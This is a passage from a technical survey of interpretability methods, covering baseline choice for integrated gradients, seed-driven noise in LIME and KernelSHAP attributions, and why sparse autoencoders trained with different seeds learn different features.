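| Black | 0.591 | 0.489 | 0.132 | 0.162 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Mean colour | 0.591 | 0.490 | 0.123 | 0.156 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Random colour | 0.589 | 0.482 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 1.5 | 89.6 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.166 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
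| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.457 | 0.032 | 0.158 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.478 | 0.097 | 0.154 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Shuffled blocks of the image | 0.549 | 0.425 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 47.5 | 49.9 |

The plain colours gave similar insertion and overlap scores, but otherwise the effect depended on the network. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly changed it on ResNet101. A random colour was harmless on EVA-02 but made the attributions about 80 times less stable on ResNet101. On EVA-02, uniform noise improved the insertion score by 4.5% but reduced the overlap by 31%. A low overlap does not necessarily mean the attribution is wrong, since a classifier may rely on the background.

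Blurring helped ordinary integrated gradients a lot in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but it slightly lowered ERIG's insertion score on both networks. One likely reason is that ERIG does not multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel can get credit even with a black baseline.

Myana and colleagues also found magnification of 19 to 134 across six networks for ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline, compared with 0.8 to 4.9 for ERIG. Some of ERIG's advantage may come from giving all pixels a similar score. When scores share a large common part and differ only slightly, their relative change is small even if the ranking of the pixels changes.

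### What represents a missing word?

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and integrated gradients needs a baseline vector to replace it. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compares four baselines on a model, based on the language model RoBERTa, that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals: a vector of zeros, the average of all the embeddings, the embedding of the padding token that fills up short inputs, and the embedding of the mask token that stands for a hidden word.

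Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score changes when the words with the largest attributions are removed, and sufficiency is how much it changes when only those words are kept. Good attributions have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The choice of baseline made little difference to these measures on tweets, film reviews and personal stories, although the mask baseline was consistently the worst. The others were about equal.

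Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector, partly because the model's output for it was closest to zero. This makes the attributions add up to roughly the model's whole score, so they are easier to read, but a near-zero output doesn't show that zeros represent missing text. In the x₁x₂ example, the output is exactly zero at all three baselines, but the attributions differ completely.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a baseline represents absence only if the model saw it in training. Otherwise the output shows how the model extrapolates to an unfamiliar input rather than what the replaced token contributed. Guide Labs, where they work, built the language model Steerling-8B on this principle. The model trains by filling in text with a random share of its tokens masked, from none to all, so it learns to treat the mask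 as an absence of information. A token's attribution is the drop in the output score when the mask replaces that token.

The poor result for the mask is better evidence against using it in integrated gradients than against simply replacing one token with it. RoBERTa's original training included masks, but it hid only a small share of the words at a time, whereas the baseline hides all of them. Integrated gradients also uses inputs that blend the mask with the real word, which never occur in training.

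A trained mask also doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect between inputs. Suppose the output x₁x₂ is 1 and the trained baseline for both inputs is 0. Replacing either input with its baseline removes the whole output, so each input gets an attribution of 1 and the total is again twice the output.

Most language models learn only to predict the next token, so they have no trained mask token. A researcher can instead replace a name with another name, which keeps the text realistic but measures the effect of swapping the names rather than the effect of removing one. Researchers who look for circuits face the same choice when they write an altered prompt.

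### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP, which do not need gradients, run the model on many altered versions of an input and fit a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression's coefficients determine the attributions.

Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, describe how LIME works on a table of numbers. The software draws random points around the input, varying each column independently by about as much as it varies in the training data. It runs the model on every point and gives each a weight of exp(−d²/2κ²), where d is the point's distance from the input and κ is a setting called the kernel width. Finally, it finds the coefficients θ that minimize

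Σ weight × (output − θ₀ − θ₁z₁ − θ₂z₂ − …)²

where the z values are the point's standardized columns.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The Shapley value of an input part is the average change in output when its actual value replaces its baseline value, over every order in which the parts could be replaced. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), whichever input is replaced last adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₁ has a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ has 0. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions in both cases. Higgs and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar attributions on a small network that forecasts a chaotic system, as long as they shared a baseline.

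The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of input parts, so KernelSHAP samples subsets of the parts, called coalitions. It keeps the real values of the parts in each coalition and fills in the rest from a set of background examples, which act as the baseline. It then regresses the output on which parts it kept, weighted so that using every possible coalition would give the exact Shapley values.

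### Why the coefficients change with the seed

The model's output at a given point is the same every time, apart from rounding, so the variation comes from the choice of points. If the model were exactly linear, any adequate sample would give the same coefficients. When the model is nonlinear, a linear fit leaves some variance unexplained, and the coefficients change with the sample.

The first section's formula for the variance of a least-squares coefficient gives the approximate size of this effect. The effect grows when there are fewer samples or when the other columns predict more of a column's variance. The table shows the standard deviation of a coefficient across seeds when the unexplained variance is 1 and all samples have equal weight.

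| Samples | Uncorrelated columns | Two columns with a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.2. With 100 samples and correlated columns, the estimate would be negative in about 27% of runs, and two runs would give opposite signs about 39% of the time, because the ill-conditioned regression magnifies sampling noise.

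LIME avoids the problem of correlated columns by drawing each column independently, even if the columns are correlated in the real data. As a result, many of its points are unrealistic combinations of values. Independently drawn columns can still be correlated by chance in a small sample. With 100 columns and 110 samples, the other 99 columns predict on average about 91% of the variance of any one column, which is as harmful as a true correlation of 0.95.

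A narrow kernel reduces the effective sample size further. With 12 columns and points centred on the input, LIME's default width of ¾√12 gives an effective sample size of about 90% of the nominal size. At a third of that width, it is about 9%. Narrowing the kernel also means that the coefficients describe a smaller neighbourhood. Stadler and colleagues warn that, depending on the sample size and kernel width, a variable can have a positive effect in one run and a negative effect in another.

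### Comparing a change with the noise

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures how much of an apparent change in an explanation is only noise from the random seed. Patel trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from 12 columns of US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then explained the predictions for 120 people with KernelSHAP, using 1,500 coalitions per explanation, and with LIME, using 5,000 points per explanation.

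Repeating each method on the same inputs with different seeds gave a noise floor. The attribution to age typically changed by 0.09% of the total attribution for KernelSHAP and 0.44% for LIME. Between runs, the column rankings had a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the three most important columns were usually the same.

Next, Patel divided age into 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their bin. The trained model stayed the same. Across the six cases, KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor. LIME's attribution changed by more than the noise floor in only two cases, both with 3 bins. Without the noise floor for comparison, all six LIME changes would have looked like effects of the rounding.

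Patel proved that rounding the ages in this way is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against background examples with rounded ages. Rounding changed both the input and the baseline, so the attribution could be expected to change, and the results do not show that KernelSHAP is unstable. Rounding may also have affected the LIME results that fell below the floor. Patel used the same random points before and after rounding, which cancels much of the noise, while the floor compares runs with different points.

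This was an easy test because it had only 12 columns and thousands of samples. An explanation of an image or a long prompt may have hundreds of parts, and its noise floor could be much higher. The floor for KernelSHAP also includes only the noise from randomly choosing coalitions, not from choosing the 40 background examples. If the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, the average over 40 random people has a standard error of about 0.05. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and this average, so a new set of background examples could change them far more than a new seed, which typically moved the attribution of age by only 0.0003.

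### What it costs to reduce the variation

Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the model. A single LIME explanation would need 20,000 runs instead of 5,000. Five explanations of 5,000 runs each, with different seeds, take 25,000 runs in total. Their average is about as precise as one explanation from 25,000 runs, and comparing them also shows how much the explanations vary between seeds.

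For small inputs, KernelSHAP can avoid seed noise by using every coalition instead of a sample. Twelve columns have 4,096 coalitions, so this would take less than three times as long as using Patel's 1,500. With 30 columns, there are more than a billion coalitions.

Stadler and colleagues propose choosing LIME's points by optimal experimental design, which selects the most informative points for a given type of regression. This reduces the number of model evaluations, and a fixed design also removes random differences between LIME runs. However, a fixed set of points can miss the same curve in the model every time. Fixing the random seed similarly makes the result repeatable but no more precise.

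Integrated gradients uses no random seed, but each additional baseline requires another full calculation. Kim and colleagues used 200 steps, so trying twelve baselines would take 2,400 gradient calculations per image. Their spectral path takes only 16% more time than the straight line, but it still needs a baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues found that 300 steps were enough for short texts and took about 0.45 seconds per text. The rankings hardly changed between 50 and 1,000 steps, so a researcher who needs only the most important words can use fewer than 300.

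Averaging over many baselines removes the need to pick one, but it can hide differences between their attributions. In the x₁x₂ example, the baseline (0, 1) gives all the credit to x₁, and (1, 0) gives it all to x₂. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as the attribution for the baseline (0, 0). A reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the inputs share the credit for every baseline or each gets all of it for half the baselines.

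## Why do sparse autoencoders with different seeds learn different features?

Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different features because many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. These differences can persist however much data the researcher uses, whereas repeated runs of LIME or KernelSHAP converge on the same scores as the number of samples grows. In recent experiments, the share of features that reappeared under a new seed ranged from 30% to 92%. Much of this range comes from differences in dictionary size and in how researchers count a match.

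### How an SAE works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the b's are constant offsets. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the training loss in its general form:

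‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive, and λ sets its strength.

In the standard design, σ replaces negative values with zero, and S is the L1 norm, the sum of the feature activations. If the encoder computes 3, 1, 0.4 and −2 for four features, their activations are 3, 1, 0.4 and 0, and the penalty is 4.4λ. The penalty pushes weak activations to zero, but it also makes strong ones smaller than an accurate reconstruction requires. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the same four features have activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0.

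### Why many dictionaries fit

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so swapping two of them in both the encoder and the decoder changes the weight matrices but not the output. This is harmless in itself, but it shows that the loss is non-convex, meaning that it can have several separate minima. Suppose the best directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The swapped pair is equally good, but halfway between the two solutions both features point along (0.5, 0.5), and the SAE can only reconstruct activations on the diagonal. The minimum that gradient descent reaches therefore depends on where it starts.

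In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the valleys differ in which features they contain, not only in the order of the features. Researchers could ignore a difference in order alone. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences.

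An SAE also has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Without a limit on the number of active features, there would be infinitely many ways to write each activation as a weighted sum of feature directions.

Even with such a limit, nearly parallel features cause ill-conditioning, just as near-duplicate variables do in a probe. If two unit-length feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, a small error in the activation can cause an error up to ten times as large in the two feature activations.

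Features that form a hierarchy can be non-identifiable. Suppose a model represents music along (1, 0) and jazz along (0, 1), and every text about jazz is also about music. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a formula for adding part of the parent feature's direction (music) to the child's (jazz) without changing the sum of the features' contributions. The table applies this formula to a jazz text whose activation is (2, 1).

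| Jazz direction | Music activation | Jazz activation | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 3 | 1.41 | 4.41 |

All three versions rebuild the activation exactly with two active features. As long as the music component is always larger than the jazz component, both features respond to the same texts in every version. But the jazz directions in the last two versions are perpendicular, so comparing them would show no similarity. All three versions have the same loss in a TopK SAE. An L1 penalty favours the second because its feature activations have the smallest sum. This may be one reason why L1 SAEs sometimes agree more across seeds, but here they would agree on the wrong jazz direction, since the second version mixes music into it.

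### What a unique answer requires

Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Their theorems assume that each data point is a sum of at most k directions from an unknown dictionary. They give conditions under which the data determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

One requirement for each activation to have a single explanation is that the dictionary's spark be greater than 2k, where k is the number of features that can be active at once. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) defines the spark as the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent. It must be greater than 2k because the difference between two explanations with k active features each can involve 2k directions. In a plane, for example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) have a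 spark of 3, because no two are parallel but any one is a combination of the others. If only one feature can be active at a time, each activation has a single explanation. If two can be active, (1, 1) could be the sum of the first two directions or 1.41 times the third.

This requirement is usually mild. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary meets it if the data have at least twice as many dimensions as active features. Song and colleagues' best SAE for Pythia-160M had 20 active features, far below the limit of 384 for 768 dimensions. But a dictionary with two identical features fails the requirement, and no efficient method is known for checking a large dictionary.

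The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. The theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) requires at least k + 1 examples of every possible set of k features and assumes that any competing dictionary also meets the spark condition. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed the assumption about competing dictionaries. For randomly drawn examples, k + 1 per combination is still enough.

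For 16 features with three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, and four examples of each (2,240 in total) suffice. The rule is one more example per combination than the number of active features. For 16,384 features with 20 active, it requires about 10⁶⁷ examples, far more than the 500 million tokens Song and colleagues trained on.

These numbers are sufficient but not minimal, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In simulations of small problems, Garfinkle and Hillar recovered the dictionary almost every time with a small fraction of the number in their theorem. The requirement also falls sharply if there are no more features than dimensions. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, prove that on the order of r³/(r − k)² well-spread examples are then enough for r features with k active. With 512 features and 32 active, this is about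 600, up to a constant factor.

### Real SAEs do not meet all the conditions

Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly, which no SAE does on a language model's activations. Garfinkle and Hillar extend it to noisy data. If the reconstruction error is small enough, the error in each recovered direction is at most a constant times the reconstruction error. The constant acts as a condition number because it grows when the directions that occur together are close to linearly dependent.

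Their guarantee weakens if the researcher overestimates the number of features. If two or more features can be active at once, the guarantee no longer covers any feature once the dictionary is twice the true size. Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, or whether a fixed number exists.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the conditions under which its dictionary is unique, because it fixes the number of active features and minimizes the reconstruction error. Their proof assumes zero reconstruction error and training data that produce every possible combination of k features. With 20 active features out of 16,384, no dataset could contain more than a tiny fraction of these combinations. Even if the best dictionary is unique, the theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

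The argument works better in a toy problem with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered these directions with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1 SAEs. In so few dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 directions would score roughly 0.6 after matching, so the L1 result is hardly better than chance. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true directions, its features matched the true directions with a mean of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a mean of only 0.77. The extra features allow several good candidates for each true direction, and each run keeps different ones.

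Peng and colleagues study dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature, which may be the usual case for language models. Assuming a fixed set of true features, no two of which always occur together, they prove that a dictionary with a low enough loss recovers the most common ones. The guarantee covers a feature if it is more frequent, by some constant factor, than all the features that do not fit into the dictionary combined. As the dictionary grows, the guarantee covers a smaller share of it, although their simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

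Data from Pythia-160M are consistent with this explanation. Song and colleagues paired the features of two TopK SAEs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group of features, which were active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the most common group.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The features have no fixed order, so a researcher who compares two SAEs must first pair up their features. The simplest way is to match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary by cosine similarity. But if one SAE contains three near-copies of a direction and the other contains one, all three will match that one feature. A one-to-one matching pairs only one of the three with it. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

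The researcher can then average the similarity over all pairs or count the pairs above a threshold. The usual threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far closer than chance, since in hundreds of dimensions the nearest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. Two features that meet the threshold can still have real differences.

Three rules lie behind the main published figures:

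- Paulo and Belrose match the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately. They call a feature shared if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.
- Peng and colleagues use only the decoder directions and look for the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7.
- Song and colleagues average the absolute cosine of the decoder directions over all pairs, with no threshold.

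*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, the share above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count, so its results are easier to compare with those of other studies.

### How many features reappear

The table shows the main results for TopK SAEs. The first two rows come from Paulo and Belrose, the next two from Song and colleagues, and the last three from Peng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues used a Google model that turns a whole text into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

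| Source of the activations | Features | Measure | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Shared in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean cosine | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | Mean cosine | 0.79 |
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 91.8% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 87.0% |
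| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 54.5% |

Within a single study, larger dictionaries clearly overlap less. Paulo and Belrose also found this, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. But in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the number of matched features rose with dictionary size, from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. The largest SAE had 32,768 features, compared with 4,096 in the middle one, and matched features made up about half of the increase. Larger dictionaries therefore contain more reproducible features, along with many more that are not reproducible.

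The smallest of these SAEs has fewer features than dimensions, which makes its task easier, while the largest has nearly 11 features per dimension. All three trained for a million steps, so an average feature was active about 128 million times in the smallest SAE and 4 million times in the largest. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap, so part of the drop to 54.5% might disappear with more training. Peng and colleagues also doubled the number of active features for the largest SAE, a change that reduced the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests. They tried only one alternative seed at each size.

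Training SAEs with more seeds helps find features that any one SAE misses. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for their data levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique to one SAE however many seeds they added.

### A mean of 0.8 with many unmatched features

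A mean cosine of 0.8 sounds much better than an overlap of 30% or 42%, but the two kinds of figure are hard to compare. Suppose two SAEs have ten features each. All three of the following cases have a mean of 0.80:

| Cosines of the ten pairs | Mean | Pairs of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.80 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Six at 0.98, four at 0.53 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Four at 0.98, six at 0.68 | 0.80 | 4 |

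With a mean of 0.8, the share of pairs that reach the 0.7 threshold could be anywhere from just over a third to 100%. If 30% reach it, the mean could be as high as 0.79, but that would require all the others to fall just short. Paulo and Belrose instead found two distinct groups, one of close matches and one of pairs with low similarity.

Song and colleagues' data also include a group of pairs with low cosine similarity. In one comparison of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, 2,743 of 16,383 pairs (17%) had a similarity below 0.58. This and the overall mean of 0.82 imply that between about 54% and 83% of the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.7.

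Even the lower figure is above Paulo and Belrose's 42% for the same language model, so the metric cannot explain the whole difference. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it includes the encoder, but they found that encoder and decoder similarities usually rise and fall together. Their dictionary was also twice as large, and they trained it on the output of one feedforward layer, while Song and colleagues used the running sum of all layers' outputs up to layer 8. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each design and reported the most consistent one, which for TopK on Pythia-160M was the smallest number of active features they tried.

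### Whether L1 or TopK is more stable

The two studies disagree about which design is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even when the number of active features was similar. Song and colleagues found the opposite on both of their models. The mean was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for L1 on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for L1 on Gemma-2-2B.

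Dead features, which are almost never active and so learn very little, are part of the explanation. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many of these, and each one lowers the mean similarity. If 40% of the features were dead and had a similarity near zero, the mean would be 0.48 even if the others averaged 0.8. The number of dead features depends on training details as well as on the penalty. The best L1 setting on Pythia-160M was the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Neither design seems likely to be more stable for every model and training procedure.

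### The case for making consistency a priority

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, along with how often the features are active. They argue that people and language models spend a lot of effort labelling features, and can reuse the labels only if the same features appear in the next SAE. They also argue that when outsiders cannot inspect the training data, a feature found in several runs is more credible than one found in only one run.

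Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than as a list of the model's true features. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful division is more valuable if its parts are stable, especially when researchers rely on it to verify that a model is safe. These positions are compatible, because one SAE can give a developer many ideas about what a model represents, but a claim that the model has no feature for deception would need several SAEs, since any single one misses features that others find.

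High consistency can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect this explains why other researchers could match features so well between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the reported stability of one SAE design to shared starting weights. A researcher who maximized consistency alone might also choose a very small dictionary and lose the rarer features.

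A low matching score can also understate how much SAEs trained with different seeds have in common. In synthetic data, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found groups of features that span the same few dimensions under every seed, although the individual feature directions differ. One-to-one matching would count these features as unmatched.

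## Do the features that fail to reappear matter?

Features that rarely reappear under a new seed matter little on average. Removing them hardly changes how well an SAE reconstructs GPT-2's activations. Together they still span much the same subspace of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not simply noise. The main evidence comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2.

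### Estimating a feature's chance of reappearing

Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. The SAEs were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers chose one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a match to each of its features, counting a decoder direction as a match if its cosine similarity with the feature's was at least 0.7. The share of SAEs that contain a match estimates the feature's reappearance probability, which averaged about 0.75.

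The paper calls a feature stable if this estimate is at least 95% (a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 5% (a match in 4 or fewer). In one comparison with these settings, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. In another, 45% were stable and 8% were unstable. The remaining 38% and 47% belong to neither group. Estimating the probability takes many seeds, because with only one other SAE, a feature with a probability of 0.5 looks either perfectly reproducible or not reproducible at all.

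In other models and layers, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in one large SAE for Pythia-160M. Quadrupling the number of features in layer 4 of GPT-2 cut the unstable share from 22% to 9%, so larger dictionaries were not always less stable. In the main setting, the share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

### What unstable features contribute

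Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four randomly chosen unstable features for every stable one. By these averages, they removed about 1.6 times as many feature activations from the unstable group. They then measured the explained variance, which is the share of the variance in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reconstructs, and GPT-2's next-token loss with the altered reconstruction put back into the model.

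Removing many unstable features lowered the explained variance slightly and raised the loss modestly, while removing far fewer stable features worsened both much more.

Averaging the loss over ordinary text can hide the effect of a feature that matters only in rare situations. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, removing it hardly changes the average loss, even if the feature determines the model's answer on that token. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would have to repeat the test on texts where the behaviour occurs.

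Unstable features are also more likely to respond to substrings, and stable ones to phrases. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature based on texts that activate it. Among explanations that predicted the feature's activity reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

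### The same plane with different axes

Suppose that two features of one SAE point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two features of another point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but the second is rotated by 45 degrees. For an activation of (1, 3), the first SAE has feature activations of 1 and 3, and the second has 2.83 and 1.41. Both reconstruct it exactly. If both SAEs can reconstruct all the data exactly without negative feature activations, reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the pairs.

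The choice of SAE still matters for interventions. Setting the first feature to zero leaves (0, 3) in one SAE and (−1, 1) in the other. Setting both features to zero removes everything in the plane in either SAE, because the two SAEs find the same plane but divide it along different axes.

In this example, each axis still has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, which barely counts as a match. In four dimensions, a rotation can leave the axes with no matches at all, because every cosine between an old axis and a new one is 0.5 or −0.5.

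Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions spreads over, was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. A region of 450 dimensions is much larger than a plane, so two such regions will inevitably overlap somewhat. Even a random subspace of 475 dimensions would contain, on average, 62% of the squared length of any given direction. The better evidence is that the main directions of one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their directions also worked about equally well on another SAE.

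To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, the researchers created data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The 20 features in the plane violate the spark condition from the previous section, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 general features almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. As a group, the features learned for the plane were more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

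The SAEs probably recovered the plane only roughly. If each had spread 20 features around it at random, almost every direction in the plane would have had a match within 45 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues also recovered some of the 20 original directions by clustering the SAE's reconstruction errors, so the SAE had not used all the information the data contained about individual directions. This method required knowing how many directions to look for, so it would not work on a real model. The experiment shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but unstable features in GPT-2 may also have other causes.

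Some concepts in language models seem to need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, ages and temperatures along smooth curves. An SAE can cover a curve with a few features that span the space around it, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch. There are several equally good ways to do either, so different seeds can give different features. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose treating groups of features as the basic unit. They find the groups by checking which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another, because similar directions alone are not always enough to identify a group.

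### Claims about a feature and claims about a subspace

A claim about one named feature, such as the claim that it is the model's representation of deception, needs evidence that that feature reappears. The dictionary-wide average is not enough, since an average of 0.75 includes many features near 1 and some near 0. An unstable feature may still be a useful detector, but its direction could be one of many possible axes in the same subspace, so the researcher cannot conclude that the model treats it as a separate unit. Like Paulo and Belrose, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises against presenting SAE features as the model's true features.

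A researcher also cannot apply an unstable feature's label to its nearest counterpart in another SAE. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, out of 10, how similar in meaning the explanations of paired features were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 scored 1.7.

A claim about a subspace can hold even if none of its features reappears. To test one, a researcher should find the subspace with one SAE, check that it fits the features of others, and intervene on the whole subspace. The researcher should also compare the results with those for random subspaces of the same size, because a large subspace captures a lot by chance. But a claim about a subspace is less specific than one about a single feature. An auditor who knows that information about spelling lies somewhere in 450 dimensions still doesn't know which direction stands for "Tor".

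### Ways to raise stability

Researchers have tried to make SAEs more stable by changing the training penalty, combining several runs or tying the features to the data. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook) penalizes large weights. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) keeps each feature direction close to a weighted average of real activations. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) averages the outputs of eight SAEs, which amounts to joining their dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues compare sparsity rules and build a new SAE from features that reappear. The papers measure stability differently, so figures in different rows are not comparable.

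| Method | Stability before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty instead of TopK (GPT-2) | Unstable features fall from 9.8% to 0.3% | Explained variance falls from 89% to 83% |
| Penalty on squared weights (Pythia-70M) | Shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of live features | About 90% of features die |
| Pooling features across runs (GPT-2) | Mostly stable features, even from a small pool | Several SAEs to train |
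| Anchoring to data (image model DINOv2) | Mean cosine rises from 0.54 to 0.93 | Clustering the activations first; almost no loss of reconstruction |
| Averaging eight SAEs (Gemma-2-2B) | Mean best cosine of 0.63, against 0.27 for one SAE of the same total size | Eight SAEs to train; near-duplicate features |

The L1 result supports Paulo and Belrose in their disagreement with Song and colleagues, at least for GPT-2. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, offered a better compromise. It explained 90% of the variance, and 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK.

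The gain from penalizing weights is smaller than it looks. At one setting, the penalty raised the proportion of shared features from under 2% to 35%, but left only 1,699 of 16,384 features live. The number of shared features therefore roughly doubled, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features to check. Their explanation fits the much higher match rates that Peng and colleagues found in small dictionaries. Among features with a usable explanation, the penalty also raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0%. If features without one count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8%.

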